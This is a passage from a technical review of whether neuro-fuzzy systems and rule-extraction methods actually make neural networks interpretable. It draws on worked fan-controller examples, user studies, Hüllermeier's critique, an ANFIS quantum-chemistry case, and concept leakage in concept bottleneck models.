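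Such a rule is probably easiest to read as a score in which each degree of temperature adds 0.2 points, each per cent of humidity adds 0.05, and the fan speeds up as the total passes 7. This score is the same weighted sum that was translated into the rule.

Duch (2004), in *Uncertainty of data, fuzzy membership functions, and multi-layer perceptrons*, interprets the S-shaped curve without a special operator. His example is a cinema that admits people aged 16 or over, where the cashier estimates ages by eye. The rule is sharp, but the cashier's estimate is uncertain, so the rule is true only to a degree, which rises along an S-shaped curve as the estimated age increases. If the measurement error is Gaussian, σ matches that curve to within about 1%.

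By the same reasoning, the curve σ(0.2(t − 25)) gives roughly the probability that a room is really above 25 °C when the thermometer's typical error is 8.5 °C. The fan's hidden unit becomes the sharp rule "0.2t + 0.05h is above 7", where the sum has a typical error of 1.7. A person can understand both the rule and the error. Duch argues that keeping the fuzziness on the input side makes networks and rule systems easier to understand, and he objects that Benítez and colleagues don't show why S-shaped functions matter so much. His account also shows that a hidden unit isn't an "and" of separate conditions. If two independent sharp conditions are each true with probability 0.9, both are true with probability 0.81, but the interactive-or gives 0.988.

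### Thresholds for single inputs

A condition such as "0.2t is large" becomes readable once it turns into a statement about t. If a membership of 0.9 counts as clearly true, then 0.2t must be at least 2.2, because σ(2.2) is 0.9. The condition becomes "temperature is greater than approximately 11 °C". For humidity, the threshold is 2.2 / 0.05, or about 44%. The complete rule is then:

"If temperature is greater than approximately 11 °C, interactive-or humidity is greater than approximately 44%, interactive-or −7 is large, then add 60 points."

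The thresholds depend on the 0.9 cut-off. Mantas and colleagues put their own conditions into words using 0.75, a cut-off that would halve the thresholds here to 5.5 °C and 22%.

The condition about −7 causes more trouble. In a room at 12 °C and 45% humidity, both of the other conditions hold to degree 0.9 or more, but this one always holds to degree 0.0009, which cancels nearly all of their effect, and the rule fires only at 0.09. A reader who skipped the constant condition as a technicality would expect the fan to run at about 80%, when it runs at 25%.

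Thresholds can also lie outside the data. A weight of 0.01 on humidity would give the condition "humidity is greater than approximately 220%", which is impossible, and a weight of −0.2 on temperature would give "temperature is less than approximately −11 °C", which no living room meets. These conditions still affect the output. As the temperature rises from 10 to 30 °C, membership in the second condition falls from 0.12 to 0.002, and this drop can switch the whole rule off.

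One repair is to share out the constant among the inputs. The fan's weighted sum can take the form

s = 0.2(t − r₁) + 0.05(h − r₂)

for any r₁ and r₂ that satisfy 0.2r₁ + 0.05r₂ = 7. The constant condition disappears, and the thresholds r₁ and r₂ are now the values where each membership passes 0.5. They can lie within the range of the data whenever s is zero for some combination of inputs in that range. However, many pairs satisfy the equation:

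| Temperature condition | Humidity condition | Memberships at 26 °C and 55% | Firing strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| above about 30 °C | above about 20% | 0.31 and 0.85 | 0.72 |
| above about 25 °C | above about 40% | 0.55 and 0.68 | 0.72 |
| above about 20 °C | above about 60% | 0.77 and 0.44 | 0.72 |

These three rules give the same fan speed in every possible room, yet a person would take them for three different policies. Humidity of 30%, for example, meets the first humidity condition but not the other two. The network determines only the weighted sum of the two thresholds, so even an exact translation can contain individual thresholds that were chosen by whoever translated it.

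Castro, Mantas and Benítez addressed both problems in *Interpretation of artificial neural networks by means of fuzzy rules* (2002). They extended the 1997 method so that the rules agree with the input ranges, which required a new operator for joining the conditions, and they analysed the role of the constant terms. The extension deals with impossible thresholds, but each hidden unit still produces a rule containing every input.

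### Two rules based on similarity

With n inputs and m hidden units, the 1997 translation has m × n conditions, which Mantas and colleagues consider too many to understand. Their own translation, for networks that sort cases into two classes, always has two rules with m conditions each.

The network in question computes a number h(x) for each case x and assigns the case to class +1 if h(x) is at least zero and to class −1 otherwise. The translation starts with these rules:

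- If h(x) is approximately larger than 0, the class is +1.
- If h(x) is approximately smaller than 0, the class is −1.

The membership functions are σ(kh) and σ(−kh), where k is a large number such as 50. The blended output has the same sign as h(x), so the rules reproduce the network's classification exactly. They don't explain it, because their conditions contain the entire network. Mantas and colleagues therefore split h(x), which is a weighted sum of the hidden units' outputs, using the identity that produced the interactive-or. Each rule then has one condition for each hidden unit and one for the constant term.

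To describe what a hidden unit responds to, one method adds an extra input that always equals 1 to every case, then scales the case to length 1. The unit's weighted sum is then the length of its weight vector times the cosine of the angle between that vector and the case. Cosine is a common measure of similarity, so a rule's condition can take the form "the case is similar to weight vector 2", and a weight vector works a little like a typical case. The method needs a network whose inputs are scaled this way, so it can't be applied directly to just any trained network.

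The first test problem is XOR, a tiny but famous exercise. It has four cases with two inputs, each −1 or 1, and the right answer is +1 if the inputs differ and −1 if they are the same. The trained network has two hidden units, and the extracted rule for +1 reads roughly as follows:

"If similarity to w₂ is approximately larger than −0.06, balanced against similarity to w₁ being approximately smaller than −0.06 and −0.5 being approximately larger than 0, then the class is +1."

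The last condition is a false statement about a constant, with a membership of about 0.00000000001. The rule can still fire because the memberships near 1 are even closer to 1 than this one is to 0. Adding exponents is easier than multiplying such numbers. The constant contributes −25, clear similarity to w₂ contributes +50, and clear similarity to w₁ contributes −50.

| The case is similar to | Total | Class |
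|---|---|---|
| neither vector | −25 | −1 |
| w₂ only | +25 | +1 |
| both vectors | −25 | −1 |

Read this way, the rule is clear and correct, and its answer is −1 unless the case resembles w₂ and not w₁. Mantas and colleagues reach much the same explanation. But the contributions are 50 times the network's output weights (1 and −1) and constant (−0.5), so a reader who knew those three numbers could have found the explanation without fuzzy sets.

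Mantas and colleagues also write "larger" and "smaller" with subscripts, because each is valid only when combined with other conditions through the "or" or the "and" part of the operator. Rounding can also distort the memberships. Standard arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, so it rounds σ(50) to exactly 1. If a program evaluates the printed formula directly for a case that strongly resembles both vectors, both rules fire at full strength and their conclusions cancel. Mantas and colleagues recommend a moderate k because of limited precision. Adding the exponents also avoids the problem, but the network already does that calculation.

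### A rule for every combination

In *Are artificial neural networks white boxes?*, Kolman and Margaliot (2005) avoided the unfamiliar operator. They introduced a Mamdani-type system, the all-permutations fuzzy rule base, and showed that it is mathematically equivalent to a standard feedforward network. Its rules use an ordinary "and", and it averages their conclusions in the usual way.

The construction is easiest to follow for hidden units with the function tanh, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. Suppose a fan network has two hidden units with weighted sums y₁ and y₂, and

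speed = 50 + 20 tanh(y₁) + 10 tanh(y₂)

Each sum has two fuzzy sets, "about 1" and "about −1", with Gaussian curves of width 1. Each combination of sets has one rule, whose conclusion adds or subtracts 20 and 10 depending on the sets. The last column shows each rule's share of the total firing strength when y₁ is 0.5 and y₂ is −0.2.

| y₁ is | y₂ is | Speed | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
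| about 1 | about 1 | 80% | 0.29 |
| about 1 | about −1 | 60% | 0.44 |
| about −1 | about 1 | 40% | 0.11 |
| about −1 | about −1 | 20% | 0.16 |

The weighted average is 57.3%, exactly the network's output. The two match because, for each sum y, the share of "about 1" minus the share of "about −1" is tanh(y). As with the first fan controller, symmetrical conclusion sets of equal area give the same average, so the rules can be Mamdani rules.

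These conclusions are real fan speeds, unlike the −30 that the 1997 translation may produce, and a reader doesn't have to learn a new kind of "or". However, m hidden units need 2^m rules, and Mantas and colleagues say it is very difficult to discern any knowledge in an exact rule base of this size. The conditions also refer to y₁ and y₂, weighted sums without everyday names.

In exact form, the three translations would have the following sizes for a network with 30 inputs and 10 hidden units, leaving out the constant terms:

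| Translation | Rules | Conditions in total | Each condition concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benítez and colleagues | 10 | 300 | one input |
| Mantas and colleagues | 2 | 20 | similarity to one weight vector |
| Kolman and Margaliot | 1,024 | 10,240 | one hidden unit's weighted sum |

Even with the shortest list of rules, a reader still needs all 300 input weights to find out what the weight vectors or the hidden sums mean, so the shortest list is not the smallest model.

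Kolman and Margaliot's rules can be shortened, though, and their form shows how much each cut changes the output. If the second hidden unit in the fan network changed the speed by only 0.5 points instead of 10, deleting it would move the output by less than 0.5 and leave two rules instead of four. Each deleted unit halves the number of rules. Their monograph *Knowledge-Based Neurocomputing* (2009) has a chapter on simplifying rules.

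*Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks Using the All-Permutations Fuzzy Rule Base* (Kolman and Margaliot, 2007) tests the method on a network that recognises digits on an LED display. Each digit lights up a known pattern of segments, so anyone can check whether an extracted rule describes a 4 or a 7 correctly. This makes it a good test of whether extraction finds real knowledge, but an easy one, because the inputs are already meaningful and each segment is either on or off. Few practical problems have such a clear standard for checking the rules.

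A designer can also use the equivalence in the other direction, to convert written rules into a network, but not every set of rules converts directly. In the fan example, three numbers (50, 20 and 10) determine the speeds in all four rules. If an operator wanted 30% instead of 20% in the last row, no values for those three numbers would produce all four speeds, and the network would need another hidden unit.

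### Radial basis function networks

Under Jang and Sun's conditions, each hidden unit of a radial basis function network is already a fuzzy rule, but training gives each unit its own curve for a word such as "warm", which breaks this equivalence.

Jin and Sendhoff's *Extracting Interpretable Fuzzy Rules from RBF Networks* (2003) tackles this after the network has learned. The method groups similar curves on each input and continues the training with a penalty for differences within a group. Suppose two units have "warm" curves centred at 24 and 33 °C. With the average of the group at 28.5 °C, a penalty on the squared distances is

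λ × ((24 − 28.5)² + (33 − 28.5)²) = 40.5λ

where λ is the penalty's weight, and the widths get a similar term. As training continues, the two curves approach each other while the other curves and the conclusions adjust, which avoids the sudden disturbance that merging causes.

The result no longer reproduces the original network exactly, but its rules share a vocabulary, unlike the rules in exact translations of a multilayer perceptron.

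### Exact and approximate translations

Mantas and colleagues relate the choice between approximate and exact methods to Zadeh's principle of incompatibility between complexity and precision. They write that approximate methods gain comprehension by losing accuracy, while exact methods, including their own, leave both unchanged and provide the "same comprehension, but with other words". Taken literally, this means that an exact translation makes a network no easier to understand, although their XOR example shows that rearranging the same numbers can help a little.

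*Extracting fuzzy symbolic representation from artificial neural networks*, by Faifer, Janikow and Krawiec, describes FUZZYTREPAN, a method that approximates a trained network with a fuzzy decision tree. It extends an earlier program called TREPAN. The method ignores the network's weights. It generates artificial cases, records the network's output for each, and grows a tree to match those outputs. This approach is called pedagogical because the network acts as a teacher. It works with any kind of network and can generate as many training examples as it needs. But some artificial cases may be combinations that never occur in practice, and the tree could use branches to fit them. Faifer and colleagues added heuristics for generating the artificial data.

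Suppose a network opens a window whenever 0.2t + 0.05h is above 7, where t is the temperature in °C and h is the relative humidity in percent. The temperature at which it opens the window falls from 35 °C in completely dry air to 10 °C in completely humid air. A simpler system could ignore humidity and open the window above 22.5 °C. Over all humidities and temperatures from 0 to 40 °C, it would disagree with the network in 15.6% of the area. Splitting the humidity range into equal bands, each with its own temperature threshold, reduces the disagreement.

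| Humidity bands (one rule each) | Disagreement with the network |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15.6% |
| 2 | 7.8% |
| 4 | 3.9% |
| 8 | 2.0% |

The version with two bands is easy to remember: open the window above 29 °C if humidity is below 50%, and above 16 °C otherwise. Its fidelity, the share of cases in which the rules and the network agree, is 92%. They disagree mostly at middling humidity and at the two extremes. At 20 °C and 51% humidity, for example, the rules open the window and the network keeps it shut. The rules' threshold also drops by 12.5 °C when humidity rises from 49% to 51%, a jump that doesn't exist in the network.

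Fuzzy sets help here. Let "dry" fall in a straight line from 1 at 0% humidity to 0 at 100%, and let "humid" rise in the same way. Two rules are then enough:

- If the air is dry, the window opens above 35 °C.
- If the air is humid, the window opens above 10 °C.

Blending the two thresholds gives 35 − 0.25h, which is exactly the network's boundary. The rules can be short, exact and written in words a person would use because the network has only two inputs and one straight boundary. Each extra input requires more rules, and several hidden units make the boundary bend in ways that two thresholds can't reproduce.

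Whether exact or approximate rules are better depends on their purpose. An inspector who must find every case in which a network could do something dangerous can't rely on rules that agree with it 92% of the time, since the dangerous case may be among the other 8%. Exact rules are safe for this, but the inspector could equally examine the network itself. Approximate rules are better for someone who wants to know roughly what the network has learned, provided they come with a fidelity figure measured on realistic cases. Neither kind shows whether the network is right about the world, since a faithful translation also reproduces the network's mistakes.

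### Larger and newer networks

Later work applied the interactive-or to neuro-fuzzy networks as well. *Extended neuro-fuzzy models of multilayer perceptrons* uses it to prove that an enlarged perceptron, with Takagi-Sugeno-style formulas added, is functionally equal to a kind of fuzzy inference system, and also presents an S-shaped version of ANFIS. The proof relies on a general idea called f-duality. Any function f that can be undone turns addition into an operator on memberships:

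a ∘ b = f(f⁻¹(a) + f⁻¹(b))

With the S-shaped σ, the result is the interactive-or. So the translation is exact more because σ is reversible than because of any special connection between neural networks and fuzzy logic.

The 1997 method doesn't carry over to the many modern networks that use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, because this function can't be inverted. ReLU leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Two inputs that contribute −1 and 3 produce an output of 2, and two that contribute −2 and 3 produce an output of 1. Applying ReLU to each contribution separately gives 0 and 3 in both cases, so no operator can combine those values to produce both outputs.

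A ReLU network can still be written as rules, two for each unit: "if the sum is positive, the output is the sum" and "if the sum is not positive, the output is 0". A network with a million such units becomes a list of two million rules, and after the first layer their conditions depend on the outputs of earlier units, which nobody has named. Duch remarked that large sets of fuzzy rules are often as opaque as a neural network, and that is true of this list because it describes the same computation unit by unit.

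## Testing the claim with readers and against simpler models

Researchers need to test the rules' readability on people as well as with formulas, but they have seldom done so. Nine web searches and one search of the preprint server arXiv, in late 2026, found only a handful of studies in which people judged or used fuzzy rules. Others may exist under different names, but there is little evidence for readability, which is supposed to be the main advantage of these systems.

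### Asking people which rules are readable

In *Looking for a good fuzzy system interpretability index* (2009), Alonso, Magdalena and González-Rodríguez report a web poll they ran to evaluate the most common interpretability indexes. The answers varied so much that they at first looked completely different, but a careful comparison revealed some distinct user profiles. Alonso and colleagues concluded that no fixed numerical index would be widely accepted, and that an index has to adapt to the problem and the user's criteria. A follow-up by Alonso and Magdalena, *Combining users preferences and quality criteria into a new index*, describes a framework for building such an index. This approach fits the poll results, but two users who disagree about interpretability can't settle the disagreement with an index that adapts to each of them.

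The most detailed results come from Razak, Garibaldi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Capturing Interpretability of Hierarchical Fuzzy Systems*. At a fuzzy-systems conference in Naples, they gave 25 academics, from doctoral students to full professors, printed cards describing classifiers for iris flowers. Each classifier used the length and width of a flower's petals and sepals (the leaf-like parts below the petals) to name its species. The flat design was a single list of rules. The parallel design had one small rule base for sepals, one for petals, and one that combined their results. The serial design chained three small rule bases, each passing its result to the next.

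The participants ranked the three designs by how interpretable they seemed, once for versions with two fuzzy sets per variable and once for versions with three. They could rank designs as tied. The fuzzy index in the table is the count-based score from the same group's earlier seesaw study.

| Design | Rules | Fuzzy index | Participants ranking it first | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, two sets | 16 | 0.500 | 5 | 2.3 |
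| Parallel, two sets | 12 | 0.628 | 19 | 1.3 |
| Serial, two sets | 12 | 0.620 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Flat, three sets | 81 | 0.194 | 5 | 2.4 |
| Parallel, three sets | 27 | 0.493 | 18 | 1.4 |
| Serial, three sets | 27 | 0.493 | 4 | 2.2 |

Participants ranked the parallel design clearly first. The index partly matches their ranking, but it rates the serial design equal or nearly equal to the parallel one, whereas participants placed it close to the flat list. With three sets, the serial design needs only a third as many rules as the flat list, but this hardly improved its rank.

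The participants' comments suggest why. Several found it natural to classify the sepals and petals separately and then combine the results. The parallel design's intermediate results describe something a person can picture, while the serial design's intermediate result is harder to name. Counting rules or conditions doesn't capture this difference. Razak and colleagues think only that this parallel design matches the structure of a flower, not that parallel designs are better in general.

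Their second study used twelve controllers for a rotary crane, which has six inputs. In an online survey, forty people compared 20 pairs of controllers, choosing the more interpretable one in each pair or calling them equal. Razak and colleagues then computed the index in eight ways, varying how it combined the scores of the small rule bases, and counted how many people agreed with it on each pair.

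On average, the eight versions agreed with between 13 and 17 of the 40 people. Picking one of the three answers at random would match about 13. Respondents disagreed so much that even giving the most popular answer to every question would match only 20. The best version therefore achieves roughly half of the improvement over guessing that an index could make, and this overstates its performance, because the same answers were used to choose the version and to score it.

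In some cases all eight versions gave the opposite ranking to the respondents. Each version scored the single flat controller much lower than either of two controllers that split it into two parts, but the respondents preferred the flat one, by 21 to 11 in one pair and 20 to 12 in the other, with 8 undecided each time. They saw only the layout and the rule structures, and the crane's variables mean less to most people than petals do. Splitting a rule base probably helps a reader only if the parts make sense on their own.

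Other studies point the same way but add little detail. Rosli Razak, Garibaldi and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretability and Complexity of Design in the Creation of Fuzzy Logic Systems*, asked 25 expert practitioners, quite possibly the same people as in Naples, whether less complex fuzzy systems are necessarily more interpretable, and also got diverse answers. Pontoizeau, Caillière and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Fuzzy Rule Bases*, built a tool called FuzzIC that computes several criteria from the literature, and tested the criteria on users. Some captured features that made a significant difference to interpretability in practice and others mattered less than expected, which would have been useful for the field to know twenty years earlier.

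### Using rules instead of ranking them

Preferring a rule base is weak evidence of understanding it. An expert in fuzzy logic may find the rules clear and still predict their output wrongly, and the Naples participants were experts who were not asked to predict outputs.

Two studies gave readers harder tasks with crisp rules, whose conditions are either true or false. In *RuleMatrix* (2018), nine people aged 22 to 30 used an interactive display that arranged 20 rules as a matrix. The rules were extracted from a neural network that predicts diabetes, and each had one to three conditions. The participants took just under 15 minutes on average to do 12 tasks and got most of them right. One person had trouble understanding that the conditions in a rule are always joined by "and". Readers may have more trouble with this in fuzzy systems, where "and" may be a product, a minimum or, as in HTSK,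 something closer to an average.

*Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017) reports an online quiz in which 70 undergraduates, a few weeks into a machine learning course, used rule-based models to make predictions about given cases. The quiz recorded their answers and response times. Students took less than half as long with the most compact rules, which can list several values in one condition, as with the rules from two older methods. They seem to have found one ordered list, joined by "else if", slightly harder than unordered rules. The paper's explanation, a sensible guess, is that a reader has to check that the first four rules failed before applying the fifth.

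The same quiz would be much harder with ANFIS. Working out the two-rule fan controller's answer for a single room takes four membership values, two products, two formulas and a division, which few people would attempt without a calculator. A reader could estimate the answer from the words alone, but only if the curves still match those words, which the quiz would test directly. The searches turned up no such test on trained neuro-fuzzy systems.

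Readers can also get explanations of individual decisions. *Natural Language Generation of Explanations of Fuzzy Inference Decisions* describes an algorithm that identifies what gave each activated rule its strength and turns this into text, along with a protocol for evaluating such explanations. *How to Evaluate Fuzzy Linguistic Summaries and Fuzzy Association Rules?*, a pilot study on monitoring bipolar disorder and depression, notes that clear guidelines for validating explanations with people are still missing.

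### Hüllermeier's critique and the replies

The computer scientist Eyke Hüllermeier thinks the claim that fuzzy models are interpretable is poorly supported, partly because interpretability is hard to measure objectively. In *From knowledge-based to data-driven modeling of fuzzy rule-based systems*, he argues that fuzzy rules were designed for small models written by an expert and are not well suited to learning from data.

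One of his arguments is that the number of rules in a flat list grows exponentially, or nearly so, with the number of inputs, whether the rules come from a grid or from clusters. (A designer can always fix the number of clusters, so for clusters this is a claim about how many rules an accurate model needs.) Each rule covers a small, roughly rectangular region of the inputs and can't exploit the fact that some variables are unrelated to each other, so describing a relationship over the whole range takes many rules. Deep neural networks avoid the problem by building up layers of intermediate quantities.

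He also argues, under the heading "The myth of interpretability", that fuzzy models can be hard for readers to interpret. An accurate model usually needs many interacting rules. The fuzzy sets depend on a random sample, so a few outliers can shift them, and readers may disagree about their labels. It is also seldom clear whether readers will see the curves or only the words. The curves may overwhelm them with technical detail, while showing only the words means somebody has to justify them.

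Both arguments depend on a change in the person's role. An expert who writes rules already understands them, but someone who receives rules from an algorithm is, in his terms, the consumer of a model and no longer its producer.

He illustrates the older approach with eight rules that an expert wrote for dyeing polyester. They predict the strength of the colour from the temperature, the time and the concentration of dye. Under one rule, medium temperature and high concentration give a strong colour. Under another, the same conditions with a short time give a medium colour, so the two rules conflict when the process is short. If time and concentration have only the labels "low" and "high", no rule covers three of the twelve possible combinations.

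Readers can easily spot these flaws without knowing anything about dyeing, which is a point in favour of readable rules. They can find the contradiction and ask the expert about it. They would find nothing with the same check on a trained ANFIS, because every combination in its grid has a rule, and training may have made rules with strange conclusions compensate for each other.

Hüllermeier claims that rules learned from data are "not at all more interpretable than any other type of model". He reports no experiment to support this, and the claim seems too strong for small models. Kruse's two-rule breast cancer classifier is easier to check than the weights of a neural network, even with its unexplained "fuzzy0". Hüllermeier is probably right about the 242 rules that NEFCLASS found in the bank data.

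Fuzzy-systems researchers had conceded part of his argument before he made it. The editorial of a 2011 journal issue, *Special issue on interpretable fuzzy systems*, says that fuzzy systems "cannot be deemed as interpretable per se" and that designers have to impose constraints throughout the design. The disagreement is therefore about whether the constraints work and what drawbacks they have.

The usual reply to the problem of flat structure is to split the rule base into a hierarchy of small ones. With n inputs and m sets for each variable, a hierarchy in which every part has two inputs has only

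(n − 1)m²

rules, so ten inputs with three sets each need 81 rules instead of the flat grid's 59,049. The saving has a price, because a hierarchy can represent only relationships that break down in the same way. For three inputs, the function f(x, y, z) has to have the form g(x, h(y, z)), so y and z can influence the result only through a single number h.

Hüllermeier thinks that hierarchies are difficult to design, have found little use and may be even harder to interpret. In the Naples study, readers liked a hierarchy whose parts were petals and sepals but didn't much like the other one, which suggests he is partly right. More recently, *Evaluating the interpretability of a hierarchical fuzzy rule-based model for shipbreaking* (2025) trains a hierarchy on real data with a genetic algorithm and aims to make it interpretable to both its designer and its users. It also applies outside explanation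 methods to the finished model, which suggests that the rules weren't considered sufficient by themselves.

The reply to the second argument is to keep people involved. *Interpretable fuzzy systems for forward osmosis desalination* (2025) describes a system that predicts the output of a desalination process. Experts lay out its fuzzy sets and help choose its inputs, and rules that barely fire are deleted. It predicted about as well as a system whose rules came from clusters, and its sets kept their meaning. This is good evidence that systems with readable sets can predict nearly as well as those with unreadable ones, but it doesn't answer Hüllermeier's comparison with other kinds of model. Hüllermeier also accepts the approach, and reports that a hybrid in which an expert supplies the rules and the numbers are calibrated from data worked well for the dyeing problem. He prefers fuzzy pattern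 trees, though, where each branching point combines the degrees below it with a simple operation such as "and" or an average.

### When a simpler model serves the reader better

Hüllermeier points out that large decision trees also become hard to read, so the fair comparison is between models of similar size. The searches found no study that gave the same readers both a trained fuzzy rule base and a short tree, a crisp rule list or a linear formula. Without such a study, the best available way to compare these models is by what a reader must do to understand each one.

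Fuzzy sets often make no difference to yes-or-no decisions, because a full grid of rules in which the strongest rule decides is equivalent to a lookup table of rectangular cells, as Klose showed. For example, a grid that opens a window when the room is "warm" and "humid" might amount to "above 20 °C and above 50% humidity". This crisp rule gives the same answers and shows the thresholds, which the fuzzy labels leave out. Hüllermeier similarly argues that such classifiers lose most of the smooth blending that makes fuzzy systems attractive. The fuzzy version records how close a case is to the boundary, but someone who knows the thresholds can see that too.

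The case for fuzzy rules is stronger when the output is a number and one input changes the effect of another. Suppose a fan should follow two rules, where t is the temperature in °C:

- If the air is dry, speed = t + 10.
- If the air is humid, speed = 2t.

"Dry" falls in a straight line from 1 at 0% humidity to 0 at 100%, and "humid" rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 over the same range. The table compares these rules with the best-fitting linear formula and with a decision tree that splits at 20 °C and 50% humidity. The comparison covers temperatures from 10 to 30 °C and all humidities (h, in per cent).

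| Model | What the reader sees | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Two fuzzy rules | t + 10 when dry, 2t when humid, blended in between | none |
| Linear formula | 1.5t + 0.1h | 5 points |
| Tree with four outcomes | 26%, 29%, 39% or 46% | 14 points |

The example favours the fuzzy rules because they define the right answer, but an operator might still choose the linear formula, which is never wrong by more than 5 points and is easy to work out mentally. Each of its coefficients also gives the full effect of its input, so one more degree always adds 1.5 points, whereas in a typical ANFIS an extra degree also shifts weight between the rules. However, the formula misses the fact that humidity makes no difference at 10 °C and a lot at 30 °C, which someone who wants to know why the fan behaves as it does would learn from the rules.

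The tree does badly here because its output jumps between values. It would be the best model for a fan with a few fixed settings. To fit such data, a fuzzy system would have to sharpen its membership curves until they were effectively thresholds.

On measured data, either a neuro-fuzzy model or a simpler one may do better. On the breast cancer data, discriminant analysis, which uses a weighted sum of the inputs, made slightly fewer errors than Kruse's two-rule NEFCLASS, although two rules in words are arguably easier to check than a weighted sum. A builder who claims that a neuro-fuzzy model is the readable choice should at least train a short tree and a sparse linear model on the same data. Most papers compare the neuro-fuzzy model with a large neural network, which is easier to beat.

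### The word "interpretable" in a study of quantum wavefunctions

In *Fuzzy Neural Network Performance and Interpretability of Quantum Wavefunction Probability Predictions*, Zanineli, Monteiro and colleagues (2025) trained ANFIS models on the simplest molecule, the hydrogen molecular ion, in which two protons share one electron. The models predicted the probability of finding the electron at a given position in a plane through the molecule, with x running along the line between the protons and y across it. The 200 data points came from an earlier neural network trained to satisfy the Schrödinger equation.

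Zanineli and colleagues compared ANFIS with an ordinary neural network of 2,305 parameters. They report an R² of 0.99 for the network and 0.95 for ANFIS with Gaussian curves, but their table gives 0.97 for ANFIS on the same number of points, and a typical error about five times the network's. ANFIS was less accurate but needed only about 40 parameters, and they argue for it on the grounds of interpretability.

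Zanineli and colleagues describe three rules, called "low", "medium" and "high", but the reported totals of 39 and 45 parameters fit a full grid of nine. Three fuzzy sets on each of two inputs need 12 numbers with Gaussian curves or 18 with bell curves, and nine conclusions of three numbers each add 27. The three "rules" are therefore probably the three fuzzy sets on each input. The paper plots these sets but gives none of the nine formulas for the probability each rule leads to.

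The paper does print one rule in words: "IF x is near-proton₁ AND y is low-distance, THEN probability is high". None of these phrases comes from the trained model. The sets have the labels "low", "medium" and "high", which for x would mean left, middle and right. A rule in ANFIS concludes with a formula, so "probability is high" is at best an interpretation of one. The table sorts the paper's main statements by source.

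| Statement | What the trained model contributes | What the researchers already knew |
|---|---|---|
| The curves mark the protons | Centres at ±1.2 along x | Where the protons are |
| Narrow curves mean a confined electron | Widths such as 0.5 and 2.0 | That the electron gathers near the protons |
| The rule above reflects quantum superposition | Nothing, since it learned from probabilities and not from the wave amplitudes that interfere | The theory of superposition |
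| x matters more than y | Possibly the shapes of the curves, though every rule in a grid uses both inputs | That the molecule lies along x |
| The model misses the sharp peaks at the protons | A map of its errors | Why the peaks are sharp |

The centres in the first row, which looks like the best evidence, don't match the protons' real positions. Zanineli and colleagues give the centres as ±1.2 Å and say that they match the protons' equilibrium positions, but in the real ion the protons are about 1.06 Å apart, which puts them at ±0.53 Å. The unit may be a slip, because the paper's equations use atomic units, in which 1.2 is about 0.64 Å. That is closer but still not a match. Also, the centre of a fuzzy set only shows where x belongs fully to that set. Whether the probability is high there depends on the missing formulas.

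The widths have the same weakness. Training adjusts them together with the rules' conclusions to reduce the error, so a curve can be narrow even if the electron is not confined to that width.

Zanineli and colleagues acknowledge that the model doesn't necessarily give new physical insight, and say its value lies in rediscovering known relationships in a form people can inspect. That is a reasonable aim, and a small molecule with a known answer is the right place to try it. But recognising a familiar pattern is much easier than discovering it, so a better test would be to ask someone who doesn't know where the protons are to locate them from the trained curves and formulas.

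A standard textbook approximation also gives a simpler readable model of this molecule. It adds one exponentially decaying wave centred on each proton and squares the sum. The paper plots it next to the data as a reference but leaves it out of the accuracy table. Each part of the formula has a physical meaning, and a physicist would probably find it more informative than nine blended planes.

### Leakage in concept bottleneck models

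Labels that stop matching what they name are also a problem in newer networks. A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that first scores a set of named concepts, such as "warm", and then calculates its answer from those scores alone. People supply the correct concepts for the training examples. The design is meant to let a reader follow the last step and correct a concept that the network got wrong.

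The trouble is that a score between 0 and 1 has room for more than one piece of information. Suppose such a network controls a fan, and gives "warm" a score of 0.90 in a warm, dry room and 0.97 in a warm, humid one. Both count as correct. If the last step is

speed = 500 × score − 410

the fan runs at 40% in the dry room and 75% in the humid one. Humidity has reached the output through a unit called "warm", which researchers call concept leakage. Someone who corrected both scores to a perfect 1 would get 90% in both rooms. Replacing the scores with plain yes or no answers and measuring how much accuracy the model loses is therefore a useful check for leakage.

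Similarly, the merged fan controller used constants of −146% and 246% to turn a tiny difference between "cool" and "warm" into a usable signal. In both cases, training rewards accurate output, and the label doesn't affect how the rest of the network uses the unit.

A fuzzy set in ANFIS depends on one input. Its "warm" can drift to the wrong temperatures or merge with "cool", but it can't contain information about humidity, and anyone can plot the curve to see how it changed. A concept unit may depend on every pixel of an image, so there is no such curve to plot. But people have labelled examples of the concept, so the unit's "warm" can be checked against an outside standard, which ordinary ANFIS training lacks. Fuzzy sets in the later layers of a stacked KANFIS have neither protection, because they apply to mixtures of inputs that nobody has labelled.
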